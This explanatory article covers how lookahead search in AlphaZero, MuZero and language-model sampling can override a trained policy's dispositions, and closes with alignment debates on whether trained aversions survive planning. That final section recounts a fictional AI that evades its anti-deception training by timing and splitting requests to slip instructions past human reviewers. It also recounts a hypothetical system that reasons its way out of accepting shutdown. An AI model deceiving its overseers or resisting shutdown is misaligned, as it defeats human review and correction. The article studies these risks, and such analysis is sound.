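# When search overrules a learned policy: AlphaZero, MuZero and language models that reason before acting

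## How a learned policy and a lookahead search work together

Some AI systems choose actions using a fast process and a slow one. The fast process is a policy, a trained neural network that takes in a situation and assigns a probability to each available action, with no lookahead outside the network. The slow process is a search, an explicit procedure that generates several candidate actions, evaluates where they lead and picks one. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game of shogi, is the best-known system of this kind. Developers of language models use related methods, such as drawing many answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score.

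Training gives a policy both skill and dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as playing in a human-like style or, in a language model, answering honestly and refusing harmful requests. A search overrides the policy when it selects a different action from the one the policy alone ranks first. If the search can do this, a disposition that developers saw in the policy may not show up in what the whole system does.

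*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) illustrates the need for search with an old chess sacrifice known as the Greek gift. Material is level and White has perhaps a little more space, so White looks only slightly better. But White can give up a bishop for a pawn next to the black king. The king recaptures, a knight gives check, and White then either checkmates or wins material. Suppose a policy has learned from cautious players, who seldom give up a bishop for a pawn, and assigns this capture a probability of 2 percent, but a search finds that the capture wins. In AlphaZero and its relatives, a one-line formula largely determines how to weigh the policy's probability against the search result.

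### The network and the tree

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) defines AlphaZero's network as (p, v) = f(s). The network takes a position s and returns a list of move probabilities p and a number v, which estimates the final result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that produces p is called the policy and the part that produces v is called the value network, although the two share most of their layers. Any search also needs an evaluator to score the options. AlphaZero uses the value network to score unfinished games and the rules to score finished ones.

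The search is a Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree that starts from the current position, with moves as branches and the positions they lead to as nodes. The whole tree is too large to build. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the 2016 paper on DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, puts a chess game at about 80 moves with some 35 legal choices at each, and a Go game at about 150 moves with some 250 choices. The search makes the tree shallower by using a value estimate to stop long before the game ends, and narrower by using the policy to focus on a few promising moves.

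Chess programs before AlphaZero mostly relied on minimax search, which assumes that each side plays its best move and carries one final position's score up to the root. AlphaZero averages the scores of all the positions its search has reached after a move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because stray errors in its evaluations tend to cancel, while minimax carries the largest of them to the root. AlphaZero also searched far fewer positions, about 80,000 per second in chess against 70 million for Stockfish, the champion program it played.

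### One move, step by step

The 2017 paper on AlphaZero describes the selection rule only in words. AlphaZero took its search from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and the paper on that program, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the full formula. The rule uses three numbers that the search tree stores for each move a from a position s. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move before any lookahead. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has gone through the move. Q(s,a) is the average value of everything the search has found beneath the move, and it starts at zero.

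The search then runs a fixed number of simulations, its simulation budget. AlphaZero used 800 per move in training. Each simulation starts at the root and works its way down the tree, at every node taking the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

where "total visits" sums the visits to all the moves from that node. The first term, Q, favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for exploration. It is large for moves that the policy likes, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move, since the visits to a stand in the denominator. The square root pulls the other way: while the search is busy elsewhere, the bonus of a neglected move slowly rises. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts against the average value. As visits pile up, the prior counts for less.

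When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it and runs the network on it once. The network's probabilities become the priors for the moves from that position, and its value v becomes the result of the simulation. The search then backs v up along the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and including v in each average. The next simulation uses these updated numbers.

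When the search budget runs out, AlphaZero in match play makes the move with the most visits at the root. In training games it draws a move in proportion to the visits, which gives more varied play. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaGo paper that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values are. Two lucky evaluations can give a move a high average, but they can't give it hundreds of visits. AlphaGo extended its search when the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed. The prior affects the final choice only through its earlier influence on which moves the search visited.

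An example of the Greek gift with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. White has only two moves, a quiet one with a prior of 0.98 and the bishop sacrifice with a prior of 0.02. Every simulation through the quiet move returns a value of 0.1, and every simulation through the sacrifice returns 0.6. The constant c is 1.25, and the initial tie goes to the move with the higher prior. The quiet move gets the first 86 simulations. Its shrinking bonus has then brought its total down to 0.231, while the untried sacrifice, with an average of zero, has a bonus that has grown to 0.232. The 87th simulation therefore goes to the sacrifice and returns 0.6, which raises the sacrifice's total above 0.7. The sacrifice gets all the remaining simulations. After 800 simulations, it has 714 visits and the quiet move has 86, so the program plays the sacrifice.

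That result depends on the search budget and the value network. With 150 simulations, the quiet move would still lead by 86 visits to 64, and the program would play it. If the same cautious games had also shaped the value network, so that it scored the position after the sacrifice at −0.2, the search would still try the sacrifice but give it only two of 800 visits.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 journal paper on AlphaZero by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, shows the search tree at several stages of one decision in a game against Stockfish, from 100 simulations up to a million. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 and eventually pushed one to d5. The paper gives visit counts and values but not the policy's priors, so the example doesn't show whether the policy alone would have chosen a different move.

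Overrides matter to playing strength. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, so that it always played the move it gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, and the same network with search reached 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about 75 percent of the time. Since the two players differ only where the search departs from the network's first choice, the whole gap of 2,130 points comes from overrides. The designers also relied on overrides during training. They mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move might be tried, and noted that "the search may still overrule bad moves".

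### From backgammon to AlphaZero

Combining search with a way of judging positions is about as old as computer chess. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Programs later used search to improve on a learned policy during a game. Tesauro and Galperin (2025) did this for backgammon in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1996 paper that was only recently posted online. For each legal move, their program played the game out many times with random dice, using an existing policy to make all the later decisions for both sides. It then made the move with the best average result.

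One simple network lost to TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network program by Tesauro, by 0.52 points per game on its own, but played about even with it when simulations were added. On a set of about 800 test positions, simulation cut the average loss from errors by a factor of 2.5 for a policy that moved at random and by factors of roughly 3 to 6 for trained policies. Tesauro and Galperin distrust their best figure, 6.6, because the same network had also produced the data used to grade the moves. Choosing a single move took about a million decisions by the base policy, which required a supercomputer.

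Here the program tried every legal move, without favouring those the policy preferred, and dropped a move only when the statistics indicated that it was worse than the leading move or just as good. The policy could still affect the result because it chose the remaining moves in each simulated game. A cautious policy might fail to follow up a sacrifice, making the sacrifice look bad. AlphaZero instead uses the policy to guide which moves it searches and a separate value estimate to evaluate them.

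According to Plaat, Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006 and brought Go programs up to a strong amateur level. AlphaGo added neural networks to the search. Its developers trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time, then improved a copy of it through self-play. They also trained a value network to predict the winner, and used a crude but very fast policy to play games out to the end. AlphaGo scored each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of one playout by the fast policy.

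AlphaGo's self-play policy beat its human-trained policy in more than 80 percent of their games, yet AlphaGo as a whole played better with the human-trained policy as its prior. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. The value network, however, did better when it was derived from the stronger self-play policy. Search therefore seems to work better when the policy suggests a range of promising moves and the value network evaluates positions accurately.

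AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. The match with Lee produced the celebrated Move 37, which DeepMind's chief executive singles out as creative in a retrospective ten years later (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*). The search probably overruled the learned policy on this move. The blogger katbailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that the move must have had a very high action value to overcome the very low probability that a human would play it. This is an inference from how the program works, but a reasonable one, because AlphaGo's prior predicted human moves.

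AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, trained without human games. It used one network where its predecessors had used two (Google DeepMind, 2017), and it dropped the fast playouts. Its policy learned by imitating the results of its own searches. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero followed in December and applied the method to chess and shogi. In the match reported in the 2018 paper, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

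### MuZero's learned model

All of these programs needed the rules of the game to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which looks ahead inside a model it has learned. The model has three parts. A representation function turns what the system has observed, such as the board or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, much as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

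The tree search then runs almost as before, with the dynamics function in place of the rules. The developers trained the model only to predict the policy, the value and the reward, so a hidden state can take whatever form helps with those predictions and need not correspond to a real board.

MuZero's selection rule has the same form as AlphaZero's. In MuZero, c is 1.25 plus a term that grows slowly with the number of visits, reaching only 0.04 after 800 visits. MuZero also rescales the average values to lie between 0 and 1, because video game scores have no fixed range. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games, it set new records for the average and median scores with only 50 simulations per search.

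When AlphaZero's search favours a surprising move, the positions it examined are real consequences of that move, so only their evaluation could be wrong. MuZero's search examines predicted consequences instead, so an override also depends on how accurate those predictions are.

### Three meanings of search in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that it produces one at a time. People use "search" for three rather different things that developers build on top of the model.

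One method is to choose among whole outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N complete answers from the model, an evaluator scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The evaluator may be a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a verifier, such as a program that tests whether submitted code runs correctly. The policy determines which answers are likely to be drawn, but its probabilities don't affect the choice among them, so a rare answer is selected on the same basis as a typical one.

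Tree search over partial outputs is closer to AlphaZero. Each node of the tree is an unfinished text, and each action adds the next token, sentence or proof step. An evaluator scores the unfinished texts, and the program extends the better ones and abandons the rest. The program can use the same selection rule as AlphaZero, with the language model's probabilities as priors. In practice, evaluation is difficult because half an argument often doesn't show whether the whole will be good.

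The third is a chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. It may contain an approach, a criticism of that approach and then a different attempt, so it reads much like a search. But the policy writes both the proposals and the judgments of them, and usually no outside evaluator scores the alternatives along the way. Developers do typically use an evaluator during training, when they reward chains that end in correct answers. This changes the policy, but the evaluator is no longer present when the model is in use.

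Unlike a chain of thought alone, best-of-N sampling and tree search have an explicit selection step that can go against the policy's preferences. When a model answers differently after reasoning than it would have answered at once, that can still be called an override, but the answer changed because the same policy produced more output. All three methods use more inference-time compute, meaning computation during use rather than training, so a claim that "more inference-time compute" helps or harms some disposition is hard to interpret without knowing which method it refers to. Developers also combine the methods, for example by drawing several chains of thought and using a verifier to choose among them.

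### Where a disposition can be stored

Whether a search can override a disposition depends first on whether the disposition is in the policy, the evaluator or a hard limit on the available actions.

A disposition in the policy enters the selection rule through P. It determines which moves the search tries early and often, but a good enough value can outweigh it, as it could the policy's caution in the Greek gift example. Any stylistic habit that a policy has picked up from human games can be outweighed in the same way. AlphaZero's evaluator estimates only the result of the game, so a style raises a move's value only to the extent that it helps to win.

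If the evaluator tends to score certain kinds of position higher or lower, that tendency enters the search through Q, and the search then favours moves that lead to the higher-scored positions. For example, if a designer lowered the value of every position that followed a sacrifice, more simulations would make the program better at finding lines without sacrifices. This holds only as far as the evaluator is right about the positions the search reaches. A search that picks the highest score from many candidates will also pick up the evaluator's mistakes when they make a candidate's score too high.

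A hard limit removes an action from consideration. AlphaZero sets the probability of illegal moves to zero, spreads the remainder over the legal ones, and leaves illegal moves out of its search tree, so the search can't choose them whatever their value. A very small prior, by contrast, only delays when the search tries a move.

A rule about which moves to avoid can be built into a program or learned by its network. Go players almost never fill in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. According to Silver and colleagues, all earlier Go programs used a heuristic that excluded such moves. AlphaGo Zero allowed them, so its network had to learn from experience when to avoid them. MuZero handles illegal moves both ways. Schrittwieser and colleagues block them at the root of the search tree, where the system can check with the real game, so MuZero never plays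 one. The search has no such block deeper in the tree and avoids illegal moves there only because the network has learned to give them very little probability.

The same division applies to language models. A trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the policy. A reward model that gives lower scores to harmful answers puts that tendency in the evaluator. A filter that blocks certain outputs is a hard limit, as is the absence of a tool that an agent would need to do damage. Suppose a best-of-N system has a policy that refuses most harmful requests, but a reward model that scores only how fully an answer meets the request. The refusals will make harmful answers rarer among the candidates, but the selection step won't penalize any that remain.

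## How much weight the learned policy keeps as search grows

The prior counts for less as visits accumulate, so a habit of the policy should matter less in a long search than in a short one. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that the visit counts approximately solve the problem of maximising value minus a penalty for moving away from the policy. The penalty weakens at a known rate as the number of simulations grows.

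### The problem that the visit counts solve

Let y be a probability distribution over the available actions, with y(a) the share that goes to action a. The visit counts approximate the y that maximises

Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of an action drawn from y, where Q(a) is the search's estimate of the value of a. Without the penalty, the best y would put everything on the highest-valued action. P is the prior, and the KL divergence measures how far y lies from it:

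KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a))

This is zero when y equals P, and it grows without limit as y approaches zero for any action that has a positive prior. The multiplier λ sets the price of divergence. For AlphaZero's rule it is

λ = c·√N / (|A| + N)

where c is the constant from the selection rule, N is the number of simulations that have gone through the position and |A| is the number of available actions. Once N is much larger than |A|, λ is close to c/√N, so four times as many simulations halve the penalty. Doubling c doubles it, which is why some experiments on human-like play vary c.

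The proof starts by rewriting the selection rule. Let ŷ(a) be the action's share of the visits, counting one extra visit for every action so that no share is zero. The bonus in the rule then equals λ·P(a)/ŷ(a), and the search compares actions by

Q(a) + λ·P(a)/ŷ(a)

This is also the derivative of the objective with respect to y(a) at the current shares, so each simulation adds a visit to the action where it improves the objective fastest.

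At the maximum, moving probability from one action to another can't help, so every action must have the same score. Calling that common score α and solving for y gives

y(a) = λ·P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number, slightly above the highest Q, that makes the shares add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, derive the same formula from this equal-scores condition. They also point out that the search never quite abandons a worse action. Its share of the visits shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

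If y stayed fixed during the search, no action's visit share would differ from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), or about 4 percentage points for 35 moves and 800 simulations. In practice, y changes as the search revises Q. In the Greek gift example, the formula gives the quiet move 8.6 percent of the visits after 800 simulations. It got 10.8 percent because the visits made before the search tried the sacrifice still count.

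### A habit against a slightly better action

Suppose a position has two actions and c is 1.25. The habitual action has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.50, and the disfavoured one has a prior of 0.01 and a value of 0.60. The search starts with both values, and they don't change. The third column below gives the disfavoured action's share according to the formula, and the last column gives its share if its value is 0.40 instead.

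| Simulations (N) | λ | Share if worth 0.60 | Share if worth 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 600 | 0.051 | 50% | 0.34% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 57% | 0.31% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 88% | 0.11% |

In match play, AlphaZero would switch to the action its policy disfavours after about 600 simulations. In training games, where it samples moves instead of always choosing the most visited one, it would still choose the action its policy prefers about one time in eight, even after 10,000 simulations. Reducing that to 1 percent would take about 1.5 million simulations.

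The switch comes when both shares are one half. Putting that into the equal-scores condition gives, approximately,

N ≈ (2c × difference in priors / difference in values)²

The number of simulations needed for the switch depends heavily on the difference in values. It is about 600 if the disfavoured action is better by 0.10, about 2,400 if it is better by 0.05, and about 60,000 if it is better by 0.01. Strengthening the habitual action's prior has little effect, because the difference in priors can't exceed 1. Raising that prior from 0.99 to 0.9999 moves the switch only from about 600 simulations to about 625.

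The last column shows the opposite effect. When the evaluator also rates the disfavoured action lower, search reduces that action's share below the 1 percent the policy gave it, and more simulations reduce it further. So search strengthens a tendency that the policy and the evaluator share. If a policy rarely takes a harmful action and the evaluator scores that action lower, search makes it even rarer.

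### The search has to find the value first

In the table, the value of 0.60 is known from the start, but a real search learns it only by trying the action. How long that takes depends heavily on the prior, and also on the value the program assigns to an untried action.

Suppose an untried action's value estimate starts at zero, as in AlphaGo Zero. The disfavoured action then trails by 0.50, and its bonus must make up that gap but grows slowly because the action's prior is 0.01. The first 1,793 simulations all go to the favoured action. The next one tries the disfavoured action and finds a value of 0.60. The search then concentrates on that action, which overtakes the favoured action in visits only at about 3,600 simulations instead of 600. If its estimate started at 0.50, the search would try it after about 100 simulations, and the visit counts would then follow the formula closely.

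The search wouldn't try an action with a prior of 0.0001 and a starting value of zero until about 16 million simulations. A strong preference in the learned policy survives search mainly because the search doesn't discover the alternative. Once it does, the preference has little further effect.

Grill and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of AlphaZero's method and note that the search needs many simulations before it tries some actions even once. They also built a variant of MuZero that computes y exactly from the formula and uses y instead of the visit counts to search, act and train. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the variant did much better than ordinary MuZero with 5 simulations per step, but the two were comparable from about 24 simulations. Visit counts approximate y poorly mainly when there are few simulations relative to the number of actions.

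Positions further down the tree always get fewer simulations, so λ is larger there and the policy keeps more of its weight. A policy that gives good follow-up moves low probability can therefore distort the values at the root. Frankston and Howard give a one-player example in which going left ends the game with a value of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. A program that valued the right branch by choosing between these at random would get −0.5 on average, and would go left. Their search also starts from a policy with equal probabilities, but with 1,003 simulations it puts 99.6 percent of the probability on the better follow-up. It values the right branch at 1.98 and gives it 98.4 percent of the probability at the root.

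### Zero priors and missing candidates

Grill and colleagues assume in their proofs that every prior is above zero. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a zero prior must come from another source, for example a mask that blocks illegal moves. An action with a zero prior gets no exploration bonus, however long the search runs. In the AlphaZero variant they describe, an untried action starts with the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, so an untried action with a zero prior never outscores another action.

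A zero prior excludes an action less reliably when untried actions start with a value of zero on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means a draw. If every permitted action looks like a loss, all their scores can fall below zero, and the search would then choose the forbidden action. A mask that must always exclude an action should therefore remove it from the tree, as AlphaZero's does with illegal moves, rather than only set its prior to zero.

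Some programs exclude actions from the search unintentionally. MuZero can't list every action when there are very many or when they vary continuously, like the force a robot applies to a joint. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that draws a limited number of actions from the policy and searches only among those. An action with probability 0.01 has an 82 percent chance of being absent from 20 independent draws, and the search then can't choose it, however high its value.

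Frankston and Howard's search has a similar gap. It divides the simulations among the actions in proportion to the prior, before it knows any values, and randomly rounds each share up or down. An action with a prior of 0.01 is sure of a simulation only if the budget is at least 101. If it gets none, its final probability is zero. In exchange, the program can evaluate many positions at once, which often makes searching from a single position more than 40 times faster than with the usual search. Networks trained with it match those trained with the usual search in about a third of the training time.

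Omissions like these preserve a policy's existing preferences only by chance. An action left out of one search may be considered in the next, whereas a mask excludes it every time.

### Gumbel MuZero

Leaving out actions the policy rates as unlikely can make a program play worse than its own policy. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, show this with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that samples its action from the policy scores 0.2 on average, but one that uses two simulations to examine the two most likely actions, then plays the better of them, always scores 0 because it never considers the third.

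Their program, Gumbel MuZero, chooses its candidates at random instead. It takes each action's logit, which is the logarithm of its probability up to a constant, and adds a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the action with the highest total is mathematically the same as drawing one action from the policy. Picking the top m totals draws m different actions. The program then gives all the candidates equal numbers of simulations, drops the worse half and repeats until one remains. In both the eliminations and the final choice it ranks the candidates by

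g(a) + logit(a) + σ(Q(a))

where σ is any function that rises with the value.

Without σ, the chosen action would be an ordinary draw from the policy. Adding σ can change the choice only to an action with a higher value, since the original choice already had the highest total of g and logit. The program's average value therefore can't be lower than the policy's, even with two simulations, provided the search evaluates its candidates correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on the method to handle continuous actions, likewise makes the improvement conditional on reliable value estimates.

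Danihelka and colleagues use σ(Q) = (50 + visits to the most visited action) × Q. They train the policy on a new distribution proportional to P(a)·exp(σ(Q(a))). For an action the search hasn't visited, they replace Q(a) with the average value under the policy, so that the search counts neither for nor against it.

These settings preserve the learned policy's preference much less than AlphaZero's do. In the two-action example, after one visit to each action, the multiplier is 51, so the 0.10 difference in value becomes 5.1. That multiplies the disfavoured action's odds by exp(5.1), or about 164, which is enough to overcome the 99-to-1 odds against it and give it a 62 percent share. With 200 simulations, its share is above 99.99 percent. These figures apply if the values go into the formula unscaled, but programs often rescale them first, which would change the result. Danihelka and colleagues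 report that the same constants worked for different simulation budgets, but their goal was playing strength, not fidelity to the policy.

The Gumbel method matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and did significantly better than earlier programs when simulations were few. But even many simulations can't make the search choose an action with a prior of exactly zero, because its logit is minus infinity and no finite value can offset that.

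### Penalties that don't fade

Nothing forces a designer to let the penalty shrink. Someone who wants the search to stay near an anchor policy, meaning a policy to which closeness is desirable for its own sake, can hold λ constant. This usually goes with a KL divergence taken in the other direction, KL(y, P), for which the best distribution is proportional to

P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

With λ fixed at 0.1, the disfavoured action in the example gets 2.7 percent whether the search runs 100 simulations or 10 million. More simulations can make the estimates of Q more accurate, but they don't reduce the policy's weight. If values lie between 0 and 1, this λ also means that search can shift the odds between two actions by a factor of at most exp(10), or about 22,000. That is still a large shift, so a designer who wanted to keep a dangerous action rare despite a badly mistaken evaluator would need a larger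 λ or a much smaller prior.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, let the penalty depend on how well the search knows each action. Gumbel MuZero uses one multiplier for all the actions at a position, based on visits to the most visited. In their version the new probability is proportional to

P(a) · exp(A(a)/η(a)), with η(a) = β·(1 + σ²(a)/τ²)

Here A(a) is the advantage, the action's estimated value minus the policy's average. σ² is the variance of the error in that estimate (this σ is unrelated to Gumbel MuZero's function), τ² is the variance that the designers expect among true advantages, and β is the basic strength of the penalty. If the search has barely examined an action, the error is large, so η is large and the prior determines the choice. As evidence accumulates, η falls towards β but never below it, so the prior keeps some weight even when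 the values are known perfectly. With β at 0.1, the share of the disfavoured action would level off at the same 2.7 percent.

Oren and colleagues designed the rule to improve play. On a 9×9 Go board, it raised the rating of a Gumbel version of AlphaZero by 108 Elo points with the same amount of training, and by 277 points when they also gave the network an output that predicts each action's value.

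*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) also takes uncertainty into account, but its penalty still vanishes as search grows. AlphaZero's designers arrived at their selection rule largely by trial, whereas Weichart gives a systematic way to add a prior to older rules that lack one. One of the resulting rules has a bonus with two parts, both proportional to the prior. The first part fades like AlphaZero's bonus but is also proportional to the standard deviation of the results found beneath the action. The second part doesn't depend on the standard deviation, and its penalty fades faster, roughly as log N/N. When an action's results all agree, only the second part remains.

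With 64 simulations per move in training, this rule did better than AlphaZero's on two simplified Atari games with random elements, and about equally well on the deterministic ones. Weichart tested the trained policies without search, so the results compare how well each rule trains a policy.

### Quantilizers

All of these rules balance value against closeness to the policy, so a large enough error in the values can still move the agent far from the policy. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, from a 2016 workshop paper, limit how far it can move, no matter how high the evaluator scores an action. *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem they address with an agent whose only goal is to win money on the stock market. Such an agent would have no reason to care whether it causes a crash.

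A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P, such as the probability that a human would take each action. It ranks the actions by the evaluator's score and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to P. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only actions with nonzero probability under P.

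The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Suppose each action has a cost k(a), zero or more, that the evaluator misses entirely. The base distribution's expected cost is Σ P(a)·k(a). The quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q, so that the total is 1 again, and gives the rest zero. No action ends up with a probability above P(a)/q, and therefore

expected cost ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)·k(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

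Suppose one in every thousand actions a human takes does 1,000 units of unmeasured damage, an average of 1 unit per action. In the worst case, the evaluator ranks all the damaging actions at the top. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then takes a damaging action 1 percent of the time, which raises the average to 10 units. A maximiser takes one every time, so its average is 1,000 units.

In the two-action example, the same quantilizer chooses the disfavoured action 10 percent of the time. More simulations may correct its ranking of the actions, but they can't raise that percentage. After 800 simulations, AlphaZero's visit share for that action is already 57 times the prior. In match play, AlphaZero plays the most-visited action, so it chooses this one every time.

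That last step would forfeit the guarantee even if the penalty were fixed. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that an agent that penalizes unusual actions in its score and then takes the single best action may choose the same action every time, and the hidden cost of that action may have no limit. Carey also restates Taylor's result that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score of any strategy that raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

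The bound depends on how safe the base distribution is. If a human would do serious damage one time in ten, a bound of ten times the human rate allows it every time. The bound also assumes that any effect the evaluator misses is harmful. Carey notes that if unmeasured effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop an ordinary action with a large benefit that nobody had measured.

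MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row, each with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion (10¹⁰) times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If only that sequence causes some cost, the expected cost could grow by the same factor. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to policies for Markov decision processes, which model sequential choices where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. It replaces the unknown cost of a single choice with an unknown penalty in the reward, so it has to assume more than the one-step bound does about how costs arise over time.

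## Arguments over whether trained dispositions survive planning

The formulas above give each action its own prior and value, but developers usually care more about results than about single actions. For example, they want a model not to mislead anyone, and a model could mislead people through many sequences of harmless-looking steps. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about how much a trained disposition matters once a system plans several steps ahead. They have argued mostly from thought experiments and from how AlphaGo and its successors work.

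### Planning around a trained aversion

Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a good enough planner will get around its training. His example is a fictional AI that designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to human lab workers. Its developers have trained it against deception, which has given it internal mechanisms that detect and shut down the beginnings of deceptive thinking.

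The AI notices that the laboratory takes longer to start work when the instructions are long. This happens because people stop to review long instructions and often discard them. The AI never reaches this explanation, because thinking about the review is a first step towards evading it, and the mechanisms suppress that thought. It also doesn't remember any rejected instructions, because its developers followed older safety advice and kept interruptions out of its memory. It uses the delays it does remember to estimate a more than 1 percent chance that the next batch will tie up the laboratory for 200 years. It has learned to avoid accidents on that scale, so it keeps working on the problem.

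After every direct attempt stalls, the AI restates the problem in abstract form and solves that version, a method that has worked on other problems. It builds a graph in which some nodes represent the human operators and edge weights represent how carefully they tend to check its output. A brute-force search of the graph finds a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so much smaller requests first. In the real laboratory, this plan gets the long instructions past the reviewers. The mechanisms against deception don't trigger because they have never had to work on graphs, and training them to do so might make the AI worse at strategy games and network routing.

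Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to think in stranger ways. The argument behind it has five premises:

1. In some situations, deceiving people would help the system achieve its aims. This is a fact about the world, and training the system doesn't change it.
2. Training against deception teaches the system to avoid the kinds of thought and action that looked deceptive during training.
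3. A capable system can combine general methods, such as restating a problem, in ways that never came up in training.
4. Some of these combinations achieve what a deception would achieve without including any step that the system has learned to avoid.
5. Developers can't train a system to stop combining methods without making it useless for hard problems.

If all five hold, a system that plans well enough will eventually deceive people despite its training, unless something else prevents it. Soares sees two ways to avoid this. Developers could ensure that deception doesn't actually serve any of the system's aims, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods are combining into a deceptive plan. He believes the second takes far more understanding than people expect when they propose simply to penalise deception.

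The same thing can happen in a tree search. Suppose a policy gives a discouraged action a prior of 0.0001, but three ordinary steps, each with a prior of 0.3, lead to the same result. The policy on its own would take the three-step route 2.7 percent of the time, or 270 times as often as the discouraged action. A search would explore that route long before it tried the discouraged action, and would choose it if the evaluator scored the result highly enough. Masking the discouraged action would not prevent this, because the mask blocks only the action, not the result. Extra computing power helps a search find such routes. In the story, the AI resorts to brute force partly because it has recently gained more computing power.

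Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives a broader reason to expect planning to override trained dispositions. He argues that many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so its abilities tend to carry over to new problems, but that nothing comparable pulls its aims towards those of its developers. He predicts that at some point a system will start to do well far outside its training, which he calls a "sharp left turn", and that its trained good behaviour won't carry over. For instance, a system trained to accept being shut down could by then work out that it can achieve almost any aim better if it keeps running. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving offspring, but people invented condoms once they were clever enough to understand this.

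The comparison with evolution remains disputed. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews the arguments on both sides. He explains the case for Soares's view by pointing out that people discovered options, such as ice cream, video games and contraception, that didn't exist when their desires evolved. People could still reason well about these options, but their desires no longer led as reliably to offspring. Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and proposes a different one, though he too ends up mostly pessimistic. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will do on their own and how closely people will supervise them.

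Another argument is that long-term planning wears away dispositions that apply only in some situations. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, imagines a person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays. On Wednesday this person is annoyed about passing up free money the day before and tries to prevent a repeat. An agent with any long-term goals has a similar incentive to merge or remove goals that come and go. Gillen is unsure how strong the incentive is or how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

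The most convincing reply came in the comments on *Deep Deceptiveness*. The AI in the story uses all its intelligence to get the experiments done, but has only a reflex against deception. If honesty were also an explicit aim, the AI would use the same intelligence to look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people, and finding one would count as progress. Two competing aims can coexist stably. An agent that maximises log A + log B, where A is progress on the experiments and B is honesty, will never give up either entirely, because the total falls without limit as A or B approaches zero.

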